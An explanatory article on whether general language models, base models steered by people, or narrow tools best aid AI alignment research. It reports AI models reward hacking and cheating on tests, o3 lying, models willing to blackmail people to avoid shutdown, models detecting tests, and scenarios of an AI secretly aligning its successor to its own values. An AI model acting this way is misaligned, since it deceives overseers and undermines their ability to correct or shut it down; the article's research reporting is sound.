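# General language models and narrow tools as aids to AI alignment research

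## What the tools are and what "narrow" means

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Most alignment research now concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers also use these models to write experiment code, generate test questions, grade results and, in some projects, carry out a study with little human help. Researchers disagree about which kind of AI system is the most useful aid and which is the safest, partly because writers use the word "narrow" to mean at least three different things.

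### What alignment researchers do

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI research and development, including safety work, into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and building datasets), running experiments, and analysing the results. Alignment researchers also read earlier work and audit models, which means investigating them for hidden or unintended behaviour. They spend much of the week deciding what to do next. *What is it like doing AI safety work*, a collection of accounts of researchers' working days, describes how William Saunders's team at OpenAI met three days a week to discuss which experiments to run and whether the code needed restructuring.

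Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) went through nearly all of these steps in *Inoculation Prompting*. They worked on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For instance, a coding model might write a program that returns the one answer the test expects and fails on everything else. A model trained on such programs learns to write more of them. For comparison, the team used an existing method that leaves training unchanged and adds a safety instruction only when people use the model. Their own method kept the bad examples but changed the instructions in the training data to ask openly for the bad behaviour. They hypothesised that a model trained this way would not learn to cheat when nobody had asked it to.

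To test the idea, the team took a public set of Python problems and paired each one with a cheating solution. They added a request for code that passes only the visible test, trained a small open model (Qwen 2, with 7 billion parameters), and then removed the request. A solution counted as correct if it passed the visible test and two unseen tests. With two of the four wordings they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions after training only on cheats than it had before training. Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much less well, which rules out the explanation that any change of prompt would have the same effect. The team repeated the exercise in three other settings. In one of them, another language model, Claude Sonnet, graded how persuasive the answers were, so an AI system was already doing part of the research. The method was also brittle.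 In a test on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" removed much of its effect.

It took longer to establish what the result meant. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) had developed the same method independently, in a paper whose title also begins with "Inoculation Prompting". They reported that a prompt as simple as "You are evil" could bring the suppressed behaviour back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, then examined this more systematically for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Inoculated models passed the standard tests for emergent misalignment but failed when the prompt resembled the one from training, and sometimes even when it had the opposite meaning. Training the model on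 its own outputs, which is closer to how Anthropic has used the method on its production models, reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Dubiński and colleagues still think the method may be worth using, provided developers know that passing the tests does not rule out misalignment.

This cycle has since repeated. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds a small set of clean examples to show the model that the good behaviour should persist without the bad, and reports substantially less leakage. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that revive the bad behaviour most strongly also produce internal states closest to those produced by the training prompt.

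Some of these steps are much easier to automate than others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts can verify success on a crisp task and reliably agree on it, while success on a fuzzy task depends on judgement and reasonable experts may differ. Writing the training code for the inoculation project was a crisp task. Deciding whether its clean test results were any evidence about a deployed model was a fuzzy one, and a reader in October 2025 could easily have got it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues add that the distinction is less clear in practice, because apparently crisp work involves many small judgement calls, such as which behaviours to test for and how to present the results.

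### From pretrained model to agent

Nearly every system in this debate starts with the same process, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed a neural network an enormous and varied body of text, and training adjusts the network's internal connection strengths, called weights, to make it better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it has been trained only to continue a text and may not follow instructions at all. In the inoculation project, the team's rule was to choose the training prompts that most strongly provoked the bad behaviour before training. The rule failed on the Qwen 2 base model because none of the prompts provoked any cheating.

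Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from an automatic check, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution, or from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model then trains to score well on those predictions.

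Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that fine-tuning InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, took under 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. People preferred the result to a pretrained model 100 times larger. Such a large gain from so little training suggests that fine-tuning mostly draws out and directs abilities the model already has from pretraining.

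A scaffold is the program around a model that feeds it prompts, gives it tools and passes its outputs on. A language model becomes an agent when its scaffold lets it plan, run code, read the results and try again over many steps. The agent can have the same weights as the model in a chat window.

### Three senses of "narrow"

People call a system narrow if it is able in few domains (narrow competence), if its developers trained it for one task (narrow training), or if it can reach few files, networks or machines (narrow access). Knowing that a system is narrow in one of these ways tells us little about whether it is narrow in the others. OpenAI was referring to competence when it argued in a 2022 document that alignment research needs only "narrower" systems, with human-level ability in the relevant domains, and that such systems would be easier to align than general-purpose ones. It also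 said these systems would not need unrestricted access to the internet, which would make their access narrower too.

A spam filter has narrow competence and wide access, since it reads every message that enters a company's mail server but can only sort them. A leading general model running in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no network connection, has access to almost nothing but is still as capable in chemistry, law and programming as it was outside. The operator can undo this narrowness of access in a minute by changing the settings, which is presumably why Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies keep track of the permissions they give to AI systems.

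Narrow training is the sense most likely to mislead, because it sounds as though it should produce narrow competence. To measure how far it does, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on a single task each (mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools), then tested them on unrelated benchmarks such as general knowledge, common sense and programming. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning to a similar level on the new task removed a substantial part of them, most sharply when that task was mathematics.

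The best predictor of the loss was how far training had moved the model's behaviour on the new task, which the authors express as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\right]$$

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one, and x is a prompt drawn from the new task τ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to possible answers, and the expression averages this over the task's prompts. A curve fitted to this average accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and for 96% in a toy experiment with images of digits and clothing. The language models were small, and the benchmarks only roughly measure what else a model can do. Still, the result suggests that "trained for one task" is a poor description of what a system can do, since such a model may have kept almost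 all of its other abilities or lost many of them, depending on the training method.

In an example closer to alignment work, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reports that the model also caught errors in answers that contained no code. Narrow training can also have harmful effects outside its task. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of misbehaviour goes on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

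### Most narrow tools are general models underneath

CriticGPT started from the same saved weights as the ChatGPT models in the study, so it was a general language model with a different last stage of training. Most of the specialised tools that alignment researchers now build have a similar origin. For example, in *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer questions about another model's internal states. These activation oracles improved as their training data grew more varied.

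The overlap goes further with the introspection adapter, which Shenoy, Yang and colleagues describe in *Introspection Adapters* (2026). They made many copies of one model, trained a different known behaviour into each, and then trained a single small add-on to the weights that causes any of the copies to describe what it has learned. The add-on has only this one job, but it works by making the target model, the model under study, report on itself, so nearly all the weights in use belong to the model being audited.

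Other tools need no special training and get their narrowness from the scaffold. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models do not disclose when asked. They then gave an AI agent different sets of tools for finding these behaviours. The most effective tools were scaffolds that used other language models to write varied test prompts. The general agent was thus using specialised tools that were themselves made of general models, which makes the whole system hard to classify as general or narrow.

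It seems more useful to treat the choice between general and narrow systems as a matter of degree along three dimensions: how broad the system's abilities are, how much of its training went into one job, and how much it can access. A laboratory can largely set these separately. For instance, it could take its most capable general model, train it only lightly for research, and restrict it to a sandbox.

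### Four positions and where they part

Four broad views about the best aid to alignment research recur in the literature.

- Use a pretrained language model with roughly human-level research skills and keep it to research work, as OpenAI proposed in 2022.
- Use a model that has no goals of its own, typically a base model, and let a person steer it at every step.
- Build separate tools that each do one research job, such as criticising an answer or reading a model's internal states.
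- Let general agents act as the researchers, proposing ideas, running the experiments and iterating on the results, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, have done on one open problem.

These camps overlap. Jan Leike co-wrote the OpenAI plan, the CriticGPT paper and the study by Wen and colleagues. Someone can hold that one approach suits today's models and another will suit later ones, or that a laboratory should use several at once.

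The views differ on three points, of which usefulness is the easiest to measure. A general agent can in principle take on any step of a project, but whether it does so better than a specialised tool or a person depends on the step and on which tool or person it is compared with. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, compared methods devised by agents with 30 ideas collected from 28 human safety researchers.

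Safety is harder to settle by experiment. OpenAI expected narrower systems to be easier to align, but conceded in the same document that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. If so, a laboratory would have to solve a good part of the alignment problem before it could safely use a model to help with the rest.

The remaining dispute is over whether people can check the tools' output. OpenAI's plan assumed that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than errors in human work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is fairly optimistic about checking experimental work, citing humanity's good record of evaluating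 normal science. It expresses more concern about conceptual work, where often the only available test is whether people find the argument convincing after thinking about it.

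## The case for a pretrained model kept to research work

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested that the field first build an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable later systems, instead of aiming directly at a complete solution. He called this a minimal viable product for alignment, after the software term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. The shorter "alignment MVP" caught on, and *Can we safely automate alignment research* uses it for AI that does alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

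OpenAI made the idea part of its official plan that August and added several claims about why language models suited the job.

### Aiming for a system that can align its successor

Leike started from the possibility that people cannot solve all of alignment themselves. Humans can currently solve only a small share of all problems, and a permanent solution to alignment may fall outside that share. A system that made better progress than its makers would help them solve problems they could not solve alone. Leike did not think it had to be smarter than the best human experts, since software can work faster than people and run as many copies at once. It could suggest a hundred research ideas, or a million, and people could pick the best. Alignment teams at the time had more projects in mind than people to carry them out, so automation would also let a laboratory make more progress by using more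 computing power.

The gain depends heavily on how much of the work the system takes over. In July 2023 Leike told Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If AI takes over a share *f* of researchers' working time, and its help costs them almost no time, each researcher's output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

which is 10 at 90%, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. The formula also shows how much the remainder matters. If people keep one task that fills 5% of their week, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, output can rise at most twentyfold, however good the AI is at everything else.

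The plan is to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in steps. People first align a system about as good at research as they are. That system works out how to align a somewhat more capable successor, while people review its work, and the successor does the same for the next one. Leike expected the first automated researcher to improve the alignment of its own next version rather than start directly on superintelligence. This means nobody has to know at the start what the final method will look like. Leike guessed that it would differ a lot from RLHF and might include formal guarantees about how a learning algorithm behaves.

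OpenAI thought it could probably start this process without any fundamentally new alignment ideas. Its main tool beyond RLHF was recursive reward modelling, in which people train a model to help them judge work they cannot easily judge alone, then use that help to train models on harder tasks. For example, someone who has not read a book will struggle to say whether a summary of it is good, so OpenAI had its model write summaries of the chapters as well. If people with this help can recognise a good alignment proposal, they can train a model to produce such proposals without having thought of them first.

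This argument depends on people being able to recognise good proposals. Leike defended that assumption by arguing that people would otherwise have no way to agree on human proposals either. Early critics replied that AI proposals differ from human ones because training rewards a model for whatever its reviewers approve, so the model may become much better at convincing them than at solving the problem. Leike agreed that people would eventually struggle to tell good proposals from merely convincing ones, and hoped that AI-assisted review would help.

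### Why OpenAI chose language models

OpenAI expected its "narrower" systems to be easier to align than both superhuman systems and general-purpose ones. The first claim is fairly intuitive, because researchers can still follow the work of a human-level system. The second is weaker, because OpenAI expected its research assistants to develop from InstructGPT, Codex (which wrote code) and WebGPT (which answered questions by browsing the web), all of which came from general pretrained models.

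Language models also come "preloaded", as OpenAI put it, with knowledge of human values from training on internet text. Jan Leike welcomed this in a December 2022 essay, reproduced in part in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*. A few years earlier, he explained, the most likely route to highly capable AI had seemed to be training agents from scratch in games. Those agents would have learned to maximise scores but learned little about what people want. A researcher can tell a language model what to do in words it already understands.

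Filan doubted that a model could learn from text how a superintelligent AI should behave. He had no precise account of this himself, so a model could hardly extract one from what he had written. Leike replied that a capable model would not need such an account, because it could tell whether people would like a given situation by predicting what they would say about it. He was more worried about getting the model to act on that knowledge, and compared a model that didn't to a very competent sociopath who knows exactly what people want and decides not to do it.

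OpenAI also argued that a language model without further training is not an independent agent and does not pursue goals of its own. Predicting the next piece of text does not necessarily require long-term planning. But Filan pointed out that people write much of the training text in pursuit of long-term goals. A scientist publishes a paper to advance a project or a career, and a model that learns to imitate scientists might pick up those goals too. Leike thought this was possible but expected it to happen late, because models tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones during pretraining, and modelling a person's plans and how the world responds to them is very complicated. He wanted researchers to measure this rather than rely on the argument.

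The work also looked manageable. OpenAI observed that people can phrase many alignment research tasks as text or code, with no need for the open internet. Leike pictured small, self-contained jobs, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment. A program would combine the results, so the model would never have to pursue an aim beyond the next few thousand words. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment well means keeping the whole problem in mind. Leike proposed describing the broader goal in the prompt but training the model on people's immediate judgement of its suggestion rather than on how the project turned out years later.

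He accepted that this might produce a weaker researcher than training on final results would. A chatbot made less capable for the sake of safety loses customers, but an internal research assistant only has to be useful to its owners, whose alternative is to hire more people. This argument seems right for a laboratory that can wait, but less so for one whose competitors are using stronger systems to speed up their research.

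### Early replies to the plan

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, supported the idea with reservations. He considered getting good alignment research out of early AI systems about as important as doing the research directly. But he thought delegation could fail if AI became dangerous before it became good at alignment, or if people couldn't tell what counted as progress. He thought they would be better placed to judge if they had done a lot of the research themselves. Some work also has to happen in sequence, so a large AI workforce that arrived late might not make up for missing groundwork.

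In his review of the plan, Akash Wasil thought OpenAI had adequately explained how it would build the assistant, but had said too little about keeping it on alignment work and nothing about how to decide when a more capable assistant was safe to build. He argued that any system that helped with alignment research would probably also help to make AI more capable, and that commercial pressure would favour that use. By his count, OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment.

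Leike anticipated this problem in March 2022, when he wrote that much of the daily work in alignment resembles ordinary machine learning research, which would probably be automated regardless. He later told Filan that if both communities benefited equally, alignment would gain more because it was smaller. This is true only if both receive the same amount of AI labour. On Wasil's figures, an assistant that tripled everyone's output would turn 100 capabilities researchers and 30 alignment researchers into the equivalent of 300 and 90, leaving the ratio unchanged. If each side instead gained the equivalent of 300 extra researchers, the totals would be 400 and 330. Whether alignment gains more therefore depends, as Wasil argued, on how a company divides its computing power.

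Another critic distinguished assisting research from doing it. A word processor assists alignment research and has no goals, but nobody would call it a plan for solving alignment. A system that could turn computing power into research progress would have to do much of the research itself. That would probably involve planning towards an end, in which case the claim that the system has no goals looks doubtful.

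Leike replied that the useful question was how much goal-directed reasoning 95% or 99% of the work required. His example was a theorem prover trained by reinforcement learning, which plans how to reach a proof but has no goals beyond finishing it. This answer is reasonable for tasks with a natural end, but it does not address Wasil's further worry that companies would turn language models into agents because agents are more useful.

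### What a preloaded model has learned about AI

The internet contains a great deal about human values, but also about AI, including stories of machines that deceive people and technical papers on how they might. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this material affects how a model behaves. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), varying only the text about AI.

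The team trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second, the team removed most documents about AI, roughly 9% of the total, and replaced them with other documents. The team trained the remaining two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

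The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts on AI safety. Each had an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, a small version of the bootstrapping step, the model has to design its own successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they are the better test of whether the effect generalises. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option.

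| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models were trained on much the same human writing, so they had presumably learned about equally well what people value. Their choices still differed widely. Knowledge of human values did not determine how a model would act when told it was an AI assistant, which fits Leike's worry about the sociopath better than it fits the more hopeful reading of "preloaded".

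A model that picks between two options at random scores 50%, so the models at 45% and 51% showed little preference either way. The rise to 51% is weak evidence of a learned preference for misbehaviour, especially as it disappeared on the textbook questions. The falls are much more convincing, because they are large and carried over to situations the synthetic documents did not cover.

Because deployed models are also fine-tuned, Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training in following instructions, which included safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model pretrained with text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure makes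 bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After fine-tuning, the models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were added throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by only two to four percentage points. However, the good documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

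These models are far too small to work as research assistants, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting over many steps with tools. The team also left out the heavy reinforcement learning that leading laboratories use. Still, the result usefully changes the "preloaded" premise. OpenAI treated the contents of pretraining as something the internet luckily happened to provide, but developers can apparently choose part of them.

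### From research assistant to automated researcher

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it at very large scale. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort, which partly answered Wasil's question about who would benefit from AI labour.

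In 2023 the company also sounded less confident that it could manage without new ideas, writing that aligning superintelligence would take scientific and technical breakthroughs. This is compatible with its 2022 statement if the automated researcher makes the breakthroughs, but people would have to solve some open problems before they could trust it to do so. The team needed a way to train a model on tasks that people cannot evaluate well, and a way to search the trained model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal states. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its checks would catch them.

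*OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, welcomed the resources but questioned how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that stood at 15%, but only for success within the plan's four years.

By this time Leike was dividing the work into running experiments and deciding what to do next. He expected the wider AI industry to automate running experiments, because writing the code, launching the job and reading the results are much the same in any branch of machine learning. The alignment field would have to automate the decisions itself, including which experiments would improve human oversight, how to better understand models' internals, and where to go after finishing a paper. Experts disagreed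 about these questions, and he thought faster progress on them would have a very large effect.

### The plan against the systems of 2026

Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and continued the work at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post arguing that the problem increasingly looks solvable, he reported that Claude was writing almost all research code, whereas a year earlier people had written most of it by hand. Claude could run standard evaluations and fine-tuning mostly on its own, did most of the transcript reading, and audited other models for misaligned behaviour. Since Sonnet 3.7, Claude had been able to pass the alignment team's interview on research brainstorming.

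In an informal poll around November 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This suggests the tools were worth about as much as enlarging a team by 11% to 33%, far less than a tenfold increase. Managers may value the tools more now that the models have improved.

OpenAI's claim that research tasks come down to text and code still holds for everything on Leike's list, and nothing on the list seems to need unrestricted internet access. The target is still a human-level system. Leike wants a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself.

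Two of the other premises no longer describe the systems in use. Claude is a general-purpose commercial model, so the assistant is not "narrower" in competence. It is also not a pretrained model out of the box, because developers now apply far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2022. Leike admits that the early results of this training made him nervous in 2025. Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the heavily trained models were willing to blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown.

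His optimism returned because fairly simple training fixed much of this. Anthropic measures alignment mainly by automated auditing, in which one AI agent tries to draw a target model into misbehaving and another model judges the outcome. On this measure, Claude improved markedly between May and November 2025. New training examples and rewards almost eliminated blackmail and similar behaviour, starting with Sonnet 4.5.

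This is decent evidence that systems near human level are easier to align than many people feared, at least where auditors know what to look for. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, partly because models can sometimes detect tests, though he thinks this explains little of the improvement in Anthropic's models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, also describes most current models as pretty well aligned.

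The premise that existing methods would be enough is more doubtful. Leike's team spent a good part of 2025 on ways to supervise hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He suggests that researchers could fine-tune a model on examples of good research taste, let it try many things and filter the findings, or stick to areas where progress can be scored. He adds that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time, though in 2023 he thought automation would matter most in deciding what to do next. These decisions can matter more than the time they take suggests, since one made in an hour can determine whether the next month of experiments is worth running.

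One reader of *Alignment is not solved* raised a related difficulty for bootstrapping. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most of the research, they are likely to share blind spots. Even well-defined tasks involve many small judgement calls, so people cannot easily isolate the risky parts and check only those. A model could then pass its errors on to the successor it helps to align, with no independent group to notice them.

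Leike expects the transition to be gradual enough for researchers to adjust their safeguards with each new model. But he writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which may leave them little time.

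## The case for models without goals, steered by a person

OpenAI planned to make its research assistant by fine-tuning a pretrained language model to follow instructions. Kees and janus (2023), in *Cyborgism*, argued that this step discards much of what makes the model useful to a researcher and brings it closer to being a dangerous agent. They proposed leaving the base model as it is and having a skilled human operator supply all the goals. They called the pair a cyborg, because the model extends the operator's own thinking instead of taking over a job. (janus is the pseudonym of a researcher who had spent about six months working intensively with GPT-3.)

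### One model, many authors

A base model continues documents. If a document opens in the middle of a trial, the model can write lines for the judge, the lawyers and a nervous witness, because such text contains all of them. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Kees and janus call such a model a simulator because repeating this step plays out the scene.

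The characters in the scene can have aims. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but he secretly wants it himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, the model has to represent what Linda and David each want and believe. It could equally continue a story in which David behaves nobly.

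The view that the simulator itself has no goals rests on how pretraining works. The model predicts text that already exists, so training never rewards it for changing what comes next. Kees and janus therefore expect that it will not make a worse prediction now to steer later text. OpenAI had made a similar point about language models without further training, but it planned to train them further.

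Proponents of models without goals argue that fine-tuning a base model into an assistant has two drawbacks. It narrows the range of text a researcher can get, because the model now answers as one character who tends to respond the same way each time and resists strange hypotheticals. It also makes the model more goal-directed, so preferences that nobody can inspect affect its response to every request. A company with a public chatbot has to accept these drawbacks to avoid embarrassing mistakes, but a researcher doesn't, because they can throw bad output away.

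GPT-3 was bad at pursuing a goal, staying coherent over a long document, keeping up with current facts and behaving reliably. An autonomous agent needs all of these abilities, so adding them to improve an assistant also helps to build dangerous agents. Kees and janus thought this was true even of a system that only answers questions, since answering hard questions well takes the same abilities. This argument about danger is weaker now, because commercial developers have since added most of these abilities and a researcher who avoids fine-tuning today does little to slow them down. The change does not affect the argument about range, which does not depend on timing.

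### Working with Loom

*Cyborgism* treats the base model's faults as strengths when a skilled person operates it. High variance is a fault in a product, where a single bad answer can matter, but it helps a researcher searching for ideas, who can keep the best outputs and discard the rest. If one output in 50 contains a useful idea, a researcher who reads 100 has an 87% chance of finding at least one. The model can also start afresh on a problem whenever the operator clears the text, which is hard for people who have spent months on a project. And it can write as a sceptical reviewer, a historian or a character in a world with different physics, without breaking character to say that it is a helpful assistant.

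Using these strengths takes suitable software. janus first met GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that showed one continuation at a time, took about 15 seconds to produce another and had no way of keeping the alternatives. After getting direct access to the model, janus built Loom, an editor that stores text as a branching tree. Suppose a researcher wants objections to a draft proposal:

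1. The researcher pastes in the draft and adds the opening of a comments section, so that a reader's reply is the likeliest continuation.
2. Loom generates several continuations, say five, and displays them as branches from the same point.
3. The researcher drops the ones that flatter or wander and picks one that makes an interesting objection.
4. The researcher may change a word or type the first half of a sentence, then generates five more continuations from there. janus usually branches again within a paragraph.
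5. When a line of thought runs dry, the researcher returns to an earlier point in the tree and follows another branch.

After ten rounds, the researcher has read 50 short passages and chosen one path out of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. This is why janus could steer a text precisely while writing very little of it. In practice, each point had anywhere from fewer than five to more than 100 continuations. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch was about 300 pages.

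janus used GPT-3 to explore concepts, criticise ideas in dialogue with simulated researchers and generate comments on drafts, but reported that it had not been massively helpful for alignment research directly. The larger benefit was indirect, because long exposure taught janus how such models behave. For example, janus described in 2020 that they reason better when they write out intermediate steps, about two years before this became widely known. This is one enthusiast's account of a model that is very weak by current standards, and Kees and janus admit that most of the evidence for their approach is anecdotal.

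### A prompt as evidence about the author

Loom's operator chooses among continuations, but the prompt determines what kind of continuations the model generates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains this by treating a prompt as evidence about where a text came from. Given that a document with this beginning exists, a good predictor infers what sort of author and situation would produce it, and continues the text accordingly.

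Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a version of GPT-3.5 wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution, which is a fair guess at what a web page with that title would say. When the document was labelled a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. The solution was vague, and OpenAI had fine-tuned this version, so the example only illustrates how a researcher might get better work by describing a better author.

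The obvious next move is to describe a superb author, for instance by asking for the best alignment paper of 2050. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 such a game would have come from two great human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an AI wrote a text, given that the text is this good:

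$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{good})=\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{AI})\,P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{AI})\,P(\text{AI})+P(\text{good}\mid\text{human})\,P(\text{human})}$$

Suppose AIs write 1% of alignment papers, and an AI is 50 times likelier than a human to write one this good. The human's chance of doing so appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{50\times0.01}{50\times0.01+1\times0.99}=\frac{0.5}{1.49}\approx34\%$$

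Although the prompt didn't mention AI, the model should now assign a probability of about one in three to the author being an AI. If AIs write 10% of the papers, that probability rises to 85%. The share of text written by AI and the quality of AI work both rise over time, so the problem gets worse as AI improves. Another version of GPT-3.5 had already written an article about the future of AI that ended with a line crediting "an AI writer".

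An AI author might be harmless, but a malign one could publish alignment work designed to mislead whoever used it. A model that predicted such an author would produce its best guess at that work, even if the model itself were neither malign nor very clever. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a human who did their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write would also be a terrible adviser. Predicting the future is therefore safe mainly if the future was going to be safe anyway.

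### Keeping the predicted author human

The remedy they find most promising is to have the model predict the work of people in a world without powerful AI. A prompt could describe a disaster that destroys the world's chip factories, or a nuclear war after which enough safety researchers survive to continue their work for decades. These events only have to be plausible enough for the model to predict that humans wrote what follows.

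This works only up to a point, because the model may assign some probability to a malign superintelligence already existing, and such a system could fake whatever the prompt describes. Suppose that probability is one in 1,000. If ordinary human events would match the prompt one time in ten, the chance that the AI is behind the text is about 1%. If they would match it one time in 1,000, the chance is about 50%. More remarkable research is less likely to come from ordinary human events, so prompting for it raises this chance.

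Hubinger and colleagues consider several other remedies and find problems with each:

- Training only on older text makes an existing superintelligence less likely in the model's view, but gives up recent data.
- Removing AI-written text from the training data might teach the model never to predict an AI author. Developers would have to catch nearly all of it, and a malign AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted.
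- Describing a world in which companies build AI safely requires some idea of how to do that.
- Splitting a project into many short predictions keeps each one plausible. But if each carries an independent 1% risk of a malign author, 100 of them carry a 63% risk of at least one.

They also suggest asking the model for less. A researcher can try increasingly demanding prompts and stop when the answers stop improving, since going further brings no benefit and raises the chance that the model will predict what an AI would write. This seems the most practical of their suggestions. It limits the model to what some conceivable group of humans could do, but that matters little to anyone who wants a human-level research assistant.

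The analysis assumes that a strong language model works as a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues think this is plausible, and they expect prediction, as a simple aim, to be easier to train into a model reliably than most other aims. They have not shown a case in which a model went wrong because it predicted text as if a malign author had written it.

### Whether an assistant is still a simulator

Most researchers now use fine-tuned assistants, so it matters how much fine-tuning changes a model. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that it changes less than *Cyborgism* supposed. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, someone who talks to Claude is talking to something like a character in a story.

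Each training example is evidence about who that character is, much as a prompt is evidence about an author. This would explain emergent misalignment, since a programmer who slips security holes into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless. It would also explain why inoculation prompting works, since writing the same code on request shows only obedience. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying with one praised for playing a bully in the school play.

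Evidence from inside the models fits this picture. Base models already contain the internal representation that distinguishes Assistant-like characters, and in them it seems to correspond to helpful, professional humans. If the Assistant is a character with familiar human traits, fine-tuning narrows the range of outputs available to the researcher but need not create a hidden agent.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the underlying model could be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it could be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For instance, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to bring out whichever character each user finds most engaging, even though no character has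 the goal of keeping users talking.

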